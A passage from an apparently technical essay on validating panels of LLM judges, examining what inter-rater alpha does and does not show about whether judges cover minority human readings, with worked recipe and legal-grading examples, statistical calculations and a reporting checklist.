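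Collecting every acceptable label can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models, all now superseded, on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when compared against people's single labels. Mistral Small ranked first when the models were compared against sets of acceptable labels, and Claude's decisions about what to filter out were 30% less consistent with people's. These sets were partly hypothetical because the datasets contained only single labels. The researchers varied an assumption about how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other.

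The designers may not need to collect many real sets. In the same experiments, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data. But a set of acceptable scores does not show which readings the rater had in mind. A cook who accepts both grades for the stew may recognise two meanings of "quick" or may just be unsure how slow cookers work, so the designers also need the cook's reasons.

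### Separating readings from slips and severity

Some disagreement comes from people who would not give the same score twice. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, treats each score as a rater's settled opinion plus random noise. The variance of different raters' scores for one item is then

τ² + σ²

where τ² is the variance of their settled opinions and σ² is the average variance of one rater's repeated scores. With one score per rater, only the sum is observable. Lail's method needs only the sum, but a test of coverage needs the two parts.

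If people grade the same items again some weeks later, half the average squared difference between a person's two scores estimates σ², the variance due to raters' own inconsistency. Suppose the scores for an essay have a variance of 6, and each person's second score differs from the first by one point. Then σ² is about 0.5, which leaves about 5.5 for lasting differences between raters.

Those lasting differences include differences in severity as well as in reading. A cook who fails the half-hour risotto may be counting working time, or may be counting total time with a limit of 25 minutes instead of 45. The stew separates the two explanations, because the strict cook fails it and the working-time cook passes it. A good test set therefore needs some contested items where the minority reading gives the higher score and some where it gives the lower score. Examiner A gave the lowest score on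 all three contested Thai answers, which made severity harder to rule out.

The designers can check whether a rater is consistent by turning the rater's reasons on half of the contested items into a rule, then using that rule to predict the rater's scores on the other half. For example, a cook who passes the stew because it needs only ten minutes of work should fail the risotto, which needs constant stirring.

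People who did not grade the items should then review the reasons, without knowing who gave them or how many raters agreed. The designers should ask these reviewers whether the rubric's wording rules out each reason. If reviewers were asked whether they share the reason, they might reject every minority reading. The designers could also mix in reasons written by the LLM judges. If the reviewers accept an LLM judge's reason that no human rater gave, the designers can ask additional qualified people whether any of them would grade that way.

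### Measuring coverage by item and by judge

Before looking at the judges' grades, the designers write down the score that each reading implies for every contested item. On a ten-point scale, this is usually a range. A score between the ranges counts for neither reading, as with the 5.5s and 6 that the main Thai judges gave C1.

They can then calculate two measures:

- Item coverage is the share of contested items on which at least one judge gives the minority score.
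- Judge coverage is the share of judges that hold the minority reading consistently. A reasonable rule for "consistently" is that the judge gives the minority score on at least 80% of contested items and grades nearly all the clear items correctly.

Suppose 20% of cooks count working time, and the website has found ten contested recipes and forty clear ones. In one panel of five judges, each judge gives the working-time grade on two contested recipes, and eight different recipes get at least one such grade. In another panel, four judges always count total time, and the fifth gives the working-time grade on eight of the ten contested recipes.

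| | Scattered panel | Panel with one working-time judge | Cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item coverage | 80% | 80% | – |
| Judges or cooks who hold the working-time reading | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Working-time grades as a share of all grades on contested recipes | 20% | 16% | 20% |

Item coverage is the same for both panels. Comparing shares of grades, as the ChaosNLI studies did, even makes the scattered panel look better, although none of its judges uses the working-time reading. A more informative test compares the share of judges that use this reading with the share of cooks who do.

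Even with the better panel, a majority-vote score would not reflect the minority reading, because the other four judges would outvote the working-time judge on every contested recipe. To show that reading, the benchmark would have to publish each judge's grades separately.

### Minority grades given by accident

On a clear recipe, both readings give the same grade, so any other grade is a slip. Suppose the judges in the scattered panel get 20% of the clear recipes wrong. If they slip equally often and independently on contested recipes, the chance that at least one of the five gives the minority grade is

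1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Slips alone would then cover about seven of the ten contested recipes, and eight or more in 31% of such panels. An item coverage of 80% is therefore no evidence that any judge considered working time. The problem is worse in large panels. If 26 independent judges each slipped only 5% of the time, 74% of contested recipes would get the minority grade from at least one judge.

Judge coverage is less likely to happen by accident. A judge that gives the minority grade by mistake 20% of the time has about one chance in 13,000 of giving it on eight or more of ten contested recipes. But a judge that chooses between the two grades at random would do so 5.5% of the time, and among 26 such judges there is a 77% chance that at least one would. Using 20 contested recipes and requiring 16 minority grades would lower the 77% chance to 14%.

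Judges may vary more on contested items than their slip rate on clear items suggests. Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, small changes to the prompt altered labels more often on texts that people also disagreed about. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) and *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) both report that judges also vary when the prompt stays the same. Each judge should therefore grade the contested items several times, and a minority grade should count only if it recurs.

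Passing the stew every time doesn't show that a judge is counting working time, because it can misread the recipe the same way each time. The designers can check this by editing the recipe. If they raise the stew's working time from ten minutes to two hours and keep the total at six hours, a judge that counts working time should switch from pass to fail. If the grade stays the same, the judge probably passed the stew for some other reason.

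### How many people to ask

A small group of raters can easily miss a minority reading because nobody in the group holds it. If a share p of qualified people hold the reading, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen raters does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 20% hold it and there are three raters, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49.

One dissenter is also weak evidence of a reading that other people share, so it is better to have enough raters to find two. The chance of finding at least two is

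1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

For p = 0.2, this first reaches 90% with 18 raters.

| Share of qualified people with the reading | Chance that three raters include at least one | Raters for a 90% chance of at least one | Raters for a 90% chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 7 | 12 |
| 20% | 49% | 11 | 18 |
| 10% | 27% | 22 | 38 |
| 5% | 14% | 45 | 77 |

These figures assume a random sample of qualified people whose readings the designers can identify without mistakes. If all the raters trained at the same institution, even 18 of them might miss a reading that is common elsewhere. Each rater only has to grade enough contested items to show which reading they hold, not the whole benchmark.

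### What a panel with no minority judge shows

If none of a benchmark's five judges applies a reading, that panel does not cover it. No further statistics are needed unless someone wants to draw a conclusion about other judges, such as next year's models.

In the study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, none of the 26 judges applied examiner A's reading consistently. If those judges were drawn independently from a large population in which a share p apply it consistently, the chance of drawing none that do is (1 − p)²⁶. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 11%, so with 95% confidence, at most about 11% of judges in that population apply the reading consistently.

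Real judges are not independent. A panel of nine judges on ChaosNLI and a panel of 21 on product listings each carried only about as much information as 2.2 to 2.6 independent votes. If the 26 Thai judges were worth 2.5 independent votes, the same formula would give an upper limit of about 70% instead of 11%.

The 70% is only illustrative. Nobody has estimated the effective votes of the Thai panel. The estimates for other panels are based on how judges' errors overlap on short labelling tasks, and that overlap may differ from how often judges share a reading of a legal rubric. The number of effective votes is also calculated from an average correlation, which does not determine the chance that no judge has the reading.

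For 26 judges, 2.5 effective votes correspond to a correlation of 0.376. If there is a 37.6% chance that all the judges are in effect copies of one model, and they are otherwise independent, the upper limit is 87%. If instead the share of judges with the reading varies smoothly from one possible panel to another (a beta-binomial model), the limit is about 51%. All of these limits are far above 11%, so 26 similar judges are much weaker evidence about future judges than 26 independent ones would be.

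### Tests of whether a judge can replace a person

Several published tests check whether a judge is a good substitute for a human rater, but passing one is not evidence that the judge covers minority readings.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* removes one human rater at a time and records, for each item, whether the judge or the removed rater came closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both. Because judges are cheaper than people, a judge can trail an expert by up to 20 percentage points and still win the comparison. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

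In a hypothetical example, ten expert cooks grade 100 recipes without slips, eight counting total time and two counting working time. A judge that always counts total time matches the other cooks at least as well as any removed cook does, so it passes. A judge that always counts working time ties with the two working-time cooks but does worse than each of the other eight on every contested recipe. It trails those eight by 30 points and fails if 30 recipes are contested, but trails by ten points and passes if only ten are. The test result therefore depends on how common contested recipes are, and it doesn't show in either case that a judge covers both readings.

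A judge can also pass the test by giving the most common score. When people rated news summaries for consistency with the source article, 89% of their scores were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B did far better on the test than the other models because it was the only one that gave 5 about as often as people did. But across all the summary ratings, its scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's.

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a version that does not require the same people to rate every item. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and recalculates alpha. The judge passes if the results show, even allowing for sampling error, that disagreement (1 − α) rises by less than a tenth. If human alpha is 0.60, for example, the new alpha must be above 0.56.

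Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different views of the correct labels, in splits ranging from nine against one to five against five. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed the test. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer mistakes than the human raters. A judge that picked between the groups' labels at random, in proportion to their sizes, passed about as often as the majority-following judge. So this test can reject a judge that consistently follows the minority reading and accept one that consistently follows neither.

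The test is also unreliable when people hardly agree. A simulated judge that labelled at random never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6–12% of runs when human alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62–92% when it was below 0.05. This happens because the test's allowance grows with human disagreement. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The Thai examiners' alpha on question 2 was −0.34, so the test would be unsuitable for that question, where coverage matters most.

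### Variants for different human perspectives

Omar and colleagues designed their main test to preserve what raters have in common, and they offer two variants for researchers who want to preserve differences. One variant also fails a judge that raises alpha too much, since such a judge hides variation among people. This variant could catch a judge that always follows the majority, but it needs a lot of data. Even a simulated judge exactly as noisy as the human raters passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300. The variant also would not show which reading a judge applies.

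The other variant runs the test separately within each group of raters. Omar and colleagues tried it on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when the test pooled all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every one of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups. These failures are weak evidence of a real difference, because they were all narrow and a model that takes 13 tests is more likely to fail one by chance.

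Testing by group would be more useful for coverage if the people in each group shared a reading. The website could test each judge separately against the total-time cooks and the working-time cooks. The test needs at least three raters per item in each group. If 20% of people hold a reading, it takes 25 raters to have a 90% chance of finding three who hold it. The designers would also have to identify the readings first. Omar and colleagues warn that choosing a panel for its diverse labels is no substitute for knowing the groups.

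### Observational equivalence

Nakamura and colleagues propose a broader standard. They call models and people "observationally equivalent" if models agree with people about as closely as people agree with one another, and if models also disagree more, both with people and with one another, on the texts people disagree about. Three doctoral students and 13 models applied the same instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies.

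In the seven studies with higher human agreement, alpha among the humans averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with the humans. In the other seven, alpha among the humans averaged 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with the humans. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, helped write the instructions, so the wording may have suited models better than people.

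A panel that always gave the label most people chose would meet most of this standard, since it would disagree with people only on texts where people disagree with each other. But the panel's members would never disagree with one another, so disagreement between models is the most relevant result for coverage.

Nakamura and colleagues measured that disagreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of models giving one of the two labels. In the studies with higher human agreement, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three students were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. The other studies gave similar figures. An 11–2 split among 13 models gives 0.26, so some models gave minority labels on contested texts. This is evidence of item coverage, but the analysis does not track each model's labels across texts. Several of the models were also small and old, and may just have made more mistakes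 on difficult texts.

Nakamura and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for one study, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between several models and the humans reached 0.54 to 0.64.

They suggest reporting a range of results for the ambiguity that remains. If 50 of 100 recipes clearly pass, 40 clearly fail and 10 are contested, the pass rate is between 50% and 60%. Writing down the readings narrows this range. If six of the contested recipes pass only on total time and the other four only on working time, the pass rate is 56% on the first reading and 54% on the second.

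### What would count against a claimed reading

Someone who gives an unusual score can always invent a reason afterwards. If a benchmark accepted every such reason as a reading, it could never call a score wrong. The checks described above answer this objection only if a claimed reading can fail them. Any of these findings would count against it:

- The rater withdraws the score after learning of a fact that he or she had overlooked.
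- The rater gives a very different score when grading the same answer again.
- The stated rule does not predict the rater's scores on new contested items.
- The majority reading with a stricter or more lenient cutoff predicts those scores equally well.
- Blind reviewers find wording in the rubric that excludes the rule.

Rarity is weaker evidence that a reading is illegitimate. If only one of 18 raters holds a reading, up to 24% of all qualified people could still hold it, at 95% confidence. If that rater passes every check, the reading is legitimate, although the benchmark's designers may reasonably decide that it is too rare to represent.

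The majority reading needs the same checks. Suppose most cooks pass a recipe because they overlooked an instruction to marinate the meat overnight, and they change their grades when someone points it out. Their original grade was a mistake, even though it was the most common one, and a panel of LLM judges that agreed on it would have reproduced that mistake.

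## What a published panel alpha supports

Few benchmarks collect the grades and reasons needed to test for a minority reading. Most report a panel alpha, sometimes with a small human check, and their conclusions from it range from modest to very broad.

### What benchmarks infer from agreement

*RECOM* (2026), a benchmark of answers to questions from Reddit, reports that three open models rated 10,000 answers with an alpha of 0.898 for relevancy and 0.853 for faithfulness. It makes the narrow claim that both figures exceed the usual threshold for reliability.

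*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), which tests how models handle under-specified questions about images, goes further. It calls an alpha of 0.867 among four judges "substantial agreement across models with different architectures". But two of the judges are versions of GPT-5 and two are versions of Gemini 2.5, so the panel contains only two model families. Four people also rated how appropriate GPT-5 mini's judgments were, and the paper concludes that the judge is "human-aligned". Rating someone else's verdict is a weak test of coverage, because a cook who would have passed the slow-cooker stew may still call a fail appropriate, and the data would then not include her own reading.

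In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored text completions for alignment from 0 to 10. GPT-4.1 mini also scored 100 of them to validate that the scores were "meaningful and reproducible". Alpha was 0.627, below even the lower customary threshold. A higher alpha would have supported only the claim that the scores were reproducible, since two judges can agree without measuring alignment.

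*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses the safer inference that if judges disagree, its results depend on "an arbitrary choice of judge model". This warning applies to one metric, noise sensitivity, for which alpha among three judges from different companies was only 0.42. A high alpha would have removed that worry for those three judges, but it would not have shown that people grade the same way.

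*SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI agents design software specifications, is more informative because it also reports human agreement. Nine LLM judgments on each rubric criterion had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.836. Two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.75 with each other, and single LLM judgments had an average kappa of 0.74 with a reviewer.

The percentages in *SLR-Eval* also show how the panel voted when the two reviewers disagreed, which happened on 89 of 852 criteria. The panel's majority vote matched one reviewer on 56 of these and the other on 33, so the panel did not simply adopt one reviewer's standard. Without the reviewers' reasons, though, nobody can tell whether they read the criteria differently or one of them made a mistake.

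### A translation benchmark with a human check

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) reports one of the fullest checks of a judge panel. In its translation task, a model translates an English sentence into one of 29 languages and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three small judge models from different companies compare the two English sentences and score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived.

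Three professional linguists scored 300 of these round trips using the same rubric and information as the judges. They did not see the judges' scores or one another's.

| | Among judges | Among linguists | Judge with linguist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.82 | 0.69 | – |
| Average correlation between two raters | 0.83 | 0.71 | about 0.65 |
| Scores within one point | 92% | 79% | – |

The average of the three judges correlated at 0.78 with the average of the three linguists. Burkert and colleagues note that this is at least as high as the 0.71 between individual linguists, and call the panel "a reliable stand-in for human consensus".

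But this compares averages with individual raters, which favours the judges. If individual linguists correlate at 0.71, the averages of two separate groups of three linguists should correlate at

3 × 0.71 / (1 + 2 × 0.71) ≈ 0.88

The fair comparison is therefore 0.78 against 0.88. The panel tracks human opinion well, but not as well as three more linguists would.

The correlations between individual raters suggest the same thing. By the calculation from the Indian-language study, a judge and a linguist who shared one standard would correlate at about √(0.83 × 0.71), or 0.77. The observed correlation of 0.65 is 15% lower, so the judges share something that the linguists do not. A panel that followed a reading held by two thirds of the linguists could produce a gap nearly this large, and so could one whose own standard differed mildly from the linguists'.

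M-GATE's designers chose one reading for each sentence, so M-GATE does not need to cover several. Every sentence except the simple controls comes with a written "target meaning" that the judges and linguists both saw. In one practice item, a speaker denies calling a man a liar but adds that his figures don't match the source documents. The target meaning is an accusation that the speaker can still deny. A back-translation that keeps the words but loses the hint scores 3. The designers also left out deliberately ambiguous sentences, since a translation usually has to settle on one sense.

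### What else moves alpha

As in the recipe example, alpha depends on the spread of the grades as well as on how closely the judges agree. Suppose two judges give the same grade to half the answers and differ by one point on the rest, so the average squared gap is 0.5. If the grades are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the expected squared gap between two grades drawn at random is 4, and interval alpha is 0.88. If 60% of the grades are 5, 30% are 4 and 10% are 3, the expected squared gap is 0.9 and alpha is 0.44.

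Researchers often check agreement on a sample balanced across low, middle and high scores, as M-GATE, *What Users Leave Unsaid* and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* did. The M-GATE judges had an alpha of 0.82 on the balanced sample but 0.77 on the full set, even though more of their scores on the full set were within one point of each other (95% against 92%). A balanced sample is good for testing judges on bad translations as well as good ones, but its alpha does not measure agreement on the benchmark's ordinary items.

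Pooling different kinds of task can hide much larger differences. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored 150 items from six datasets. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which compares the variation between items with the total variation in scores.

| Items scored from 0 to 5 | Twelve people | Six LLM judges |
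|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 0.899 | 0.632 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.930 | 0.573 |

Overall, the judges look almost as reliable as people, but not on open-ended questions or summaries. The coefficients appear to describe each group's average score, which is more reliable than any single rater's score. For six judges, a group coefficient of 0.944 corresponds to about 0.74 for one judge, and 0.573 corresponds to about 0.18. A group coefficient of this kind is not comparable with an alpha, which describes individual ratings.

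The grading scale also affected how well the judges agreed with people, though it hardly changed how well they agreed with one another. On scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, their agreement with people was 0.853, 0.805 and 0.840, while their agreement with one another was 0.944, 0.950 and 0.947. Anyone who chose a scale by panel agreement would have chosen 0–10, which led by only 0.003 and had the lowest agreement with people.

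An overall figure can also hide weakness on a small group of important items. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 models with human coders on 150 synthetic interviews about needs in refugee camps. Several models were about as reliable as experienced coders, but the models varied in how well they recognised concerns such as physical safety and discrimination, and needs that people expressed indirectly.

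### High overlap with an alpha near zero

The prevalence problem occurs in safety judging. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges answered yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's responses. Some responses gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and others answered requests involving violence or crime. The table gives the results for English.

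| Criterion | Advice: overlap | Advice: alpha | Violence: overlap | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is the response helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Is the response safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |

The judges agreed on 90% of helpfulness verdicts for both violence and advice, but alpha was four times as high for violence as for advice. Almost every advice response was judged helpful, so much of the agreement on advice could have happened by chance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting both percent agreement and alpha.

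Alpha was low for safety because Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice responses unsafe, while the other judges mostly labelled them safe. Haiku's stated reason was that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The rubric asked only whether the response was safe, so Haiku's rule is at least a plausible reading of it, though the study had no human raters who could show whether qualified people share that reading.

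Judges that apply their rules with perfect consistency can have an alpha below zero, as with the divided recipe panel. If five judges call every response safe and the sixth calls every response unsafe, alpha is about −0.20.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest considering agreement between judges when choosing a panel. Here that would probably mean dropping Haiku, the only judge that applied the stricter rule.

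### Ties, shared prompts and related models

If judges may answer "tie" or "cannot assess", their measured agreement also depends on how those answers are scored. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) works through an example of 100 pairs of verdicts, 30 of which include at least one "cannot assess". Dropping those pairs gives a kappa of 0.42, counting "cannot assess" as a fail gives 0.39, and treating it as a third label gives 0.37. The differences are small in this example, but dropping pairs also changes which items the figure covers. If judges abstain mainly on contested items, a published figure that leaves those pairs out will mostly describe agreement on the clear ones.

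Agreement across criteria can similarly be pooled or averaged. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a rubric with a kappa of 0.9 on an easy criterion and 0.2 on a hard one. Pooling all the verdicts might give 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. A dispute over readings may concern only the hard criterion and barely affect the pooled figure.

The Thai study and Song and colleagues' experiments also showed that judges agree more when they share more instructions. M-GATE gives its judges target meanings and, for the hardest sentences, sample answers with scores of 5, 3 and 1. This is good practice for a benchmark with one intended reading, but the resulting alpha reflects the examples as well as the judges. Han and Kim found that editing a rubric can raise alpha without making the judges agree more with people.

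*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* recommends reporting the correlation between judges' errors along with the number of judges when a panel consists of related models. This would make it harder to present two pairs of related models as four separate opinions.

### One judge's consistency with itself

Some papers calculate alpha from one judge's repeated scores, which measures only that judge's stability. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each with unchanged prompts. On SummaC, where judges decide whether a summary is consistent with its source, alpha across a judge's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3. On MT-Bench, where they choose the better of two conversations, the figures were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 in the same order. Even Qwen3 gave the same answer in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench items. These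 are older models, and the main judges in the Thai study were much more stable.

Turning off random sampling makes a judge's answers repeatable but not more accurate. On SummaC, Llama's accuracy was 58.4% with sampling off, slightly below the 59.1% average for single runs with sampling on. A majority vote over three runs with sampling on reached 61.4%. The other two judges showed the same pattern.

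A stable judge can also disagree with every other judge. In the safety study, GPT-4o mini gave all the advice responses the same safety label in all six languages, while Haiku labeled most of them unsafe. A stable judge can even have an obvious bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges with a test–retest reliability above 0.95 whose verdicts depended heavily on which of two answers came first.

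In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of nine annotators correlated at 0.967 on average. A judge that differed from them was therefore very unlikely to be following a minority reading within the group, even if its own scores were consistent.

### When a ranking depends on the reading

Developers sometimes accept that a panel scores too high or too low but argue that it still ranks systems correctly. The M-GATE judges scored 0.21 points lower than the linguists on average. Burkert and colleagues call this a constant offset and argue that it leaves the ranking of models unchanged, since all the models face the same judges.

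The argument is correct if the offset is constant, because subtracting 0.21 from every score leaves the order unchanged. But different readings usually lead to the same score for most answers and very different scores for a few, and systems may differ in how often they produce those few.

Suppose two systems each answer ten legal questions, and the judges score every answer from 0 to 10. A correct answer with the decisive citation gets 8, and a wrong answer gets 2. System X reaches the right conclusion every time but omits the citation in five answers. System Y always gives the citation but reaches three wrong conclusions. A correct answer without the citation gets 7 under a lenient reading and 1 under a strict one.

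| | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| System X | (5 × 8 + 5 × 7)/10 = 7.5 | (5 × 8 + 5 × 1)/10 = 4.5 |
| System Y | (7 × 8 + 3 × 2)/10 = 6.2 | (7 × 8 + 3 × 2)/10 = 6.2 |

X wins by 1.3 points on the lenient reading and loses by 1.7 on the strict one. A panel that applied either reading unanimously would have an alpha of 1.00, so alpha doesn't show that the other reading could reverse the order.

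Covering both readings would not solve the problem if the benchmark published only an average. If a third of the judges were strict, an omission would score 5 on average and X would still win, by 6.5 to 6.2. X would lose only if more than 43% of the judges were strict. Readers who consider a missing citation fatal need to see the strict scores separately.

The change in X's lead depends on two quantities:

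change in lead = difference in how often the systems omit the citation × difference between the two readings' scores

Here that is 0.5 × 6, or 3 points, enough to turn X's lead of 1.3 into a deficit of 1.7. The ranking would be safe if both systems omitted the citation equally often, or if X's lead were larger than any possible change. For example, if neither system omitted the citation in more than 10% of its answers, the lead could change by at most 0.6 points, and a lead of 1.3 would survive. Otherwise, the only way to know is to grade under both readings and check whether the same system wins.

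By this test, the M-GATE defence is partly right. The offset varied across languages. Judges scored 0.29 points below the linguists for high-resource languages and 0.35 below for the middle group, but matched them on average for low-resource languages. This variation should not affect the ranking of models, because every model translates the same sentences into the same languages. It does reduce the apparent gap between high- and low-resource languages by about 0.07 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1. That is too small to change the main finding, since German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29.

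An offset that depends on how a model fails could still change how the models rank. If judges penalised lost irony more heavily than linguists did, a model that often lost irony would rank too low. Burkert and colleagues checked for one such effect, favouritism towards models from the judge's own company, by comparing each judge with the other two, and found an effect of only 0.025 points. This method cannot detect a preference that all three judges share.

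Scores are also used to decide whether an answer passes. *BenGER* (2026), the benchmark of German legal case solutions, reports agreement on pass or fail as well as correlation, because a uniformly strict judge can rank answers well but fail too many of them.

### Which claims alpha can support

The table assumes a high alpha from judges that graded independently.

| Claim | Does panel alpha support it? | What else a reader needs |
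|---|---|---|
| Similar models would give similar scores to similar answers with the same prompt | Yes | The version of alpha and the mix of items |
| Any one judge could replace the panel | Only with further data | Each judge's average scores and its ranking of the systems |
| The panel agrees with the human majority | Only with further data | Independent human grades and a matched human baseline |
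| The scores are correct | Only with further data | A trusted answer key or expert checks, and the correlation of the judges' errors |
| The panel covers the range of legitimate human readings | No | Qualified people's readings, and each judge's grades on contested items |

The claims in the middle three rows depend mostly on the further data. A high alpha can even be evidence against coverage if people are already known to disagree about many of the items.

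### What a report should state

Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that few explained choices such as how they handled ties. Their checklist has eleven points, most of which need only numbers that a validation study already has. In short, a report should:

- name the type of score (pass or fail, a preference, a rating or a label) before naming the statistic
- for pass-or-fail verdicts, give accuracy with Cohen's kappa, and at most one of the correlation measures that are identical on such data
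- give a table of each judge's correct and incorrect passes and fails, which reveals whether it is strict or lenient
- state how it treats ties, abstentions and invalid answers, and how often they occur
- report the share of items that remain after dropping abstentions, and the cost it assigns to each kind of disagreement when there are three or more labels
- list criteria on which every verdict was the same, without silently dropping them
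- state whether it pooled all verdicts, averaged over criteria or first gave each answer one verdict
- for a panel, choose one measure of agreement and publish each judge's results separately

The advice on using a single measure also applies to panels, because alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical on pass-or-fail verdicts. With three judges, 100 items and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, alpha is only about 0.001 higher, so reporting both makes one piece of evidence look like two.

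The checklist was not designed to measure coverage. Rao and Callison-Burch assume that the human labels are reliable, and acknowledge that some disagreement on subjective tasks may be informative. A report that claims to represent expert opinion therefore needs more than the checklist. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* is a good model for part of what to add, because it groups results by human agreement and includes a held-out human for comparison.

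*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) gives 45 questions for people who use LLM judges, including what the rubric's criteria miss, whose values they embed, and whether the report gives results other than averages. Other questions cover the background of the people involved. In one study it cites, annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not.

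The most useful addition for showing coverage is a separate score for each known reading. In the legal example, the report would give X 7.5 under one reading and 4.5 under the other, give Y 6.2 under both, and state the rule used for each reading. It should also include how many qualified people held each reading and which judges, if any, applied it without being told to.

### Choosing one reading openly

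Grading everything twice costs more, and some benchmarks have good reasons to use one reading. A court may require the citation, or a company may care only whether the conclusion is right. Designers can then write the rule into the rubric and name the result accordingly, for example "score with mandatory citation", so that readers know what the number means. In that case, alpha can help show whether the judges follow the rule. Designers should choose the rule before they see the results, because in the legal example it decides which system wins.

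A written rule still needs testing on people. The M-GATE linguists all worked from the same target meanings and scoring examples, and their alpha was 0.69. The rubric gives a 4 for "minor loss of detail or nuance" and a 3 when a substantive part of the meaning is lost. Two careful linguists may disagree about which score to give when a hint is missing.
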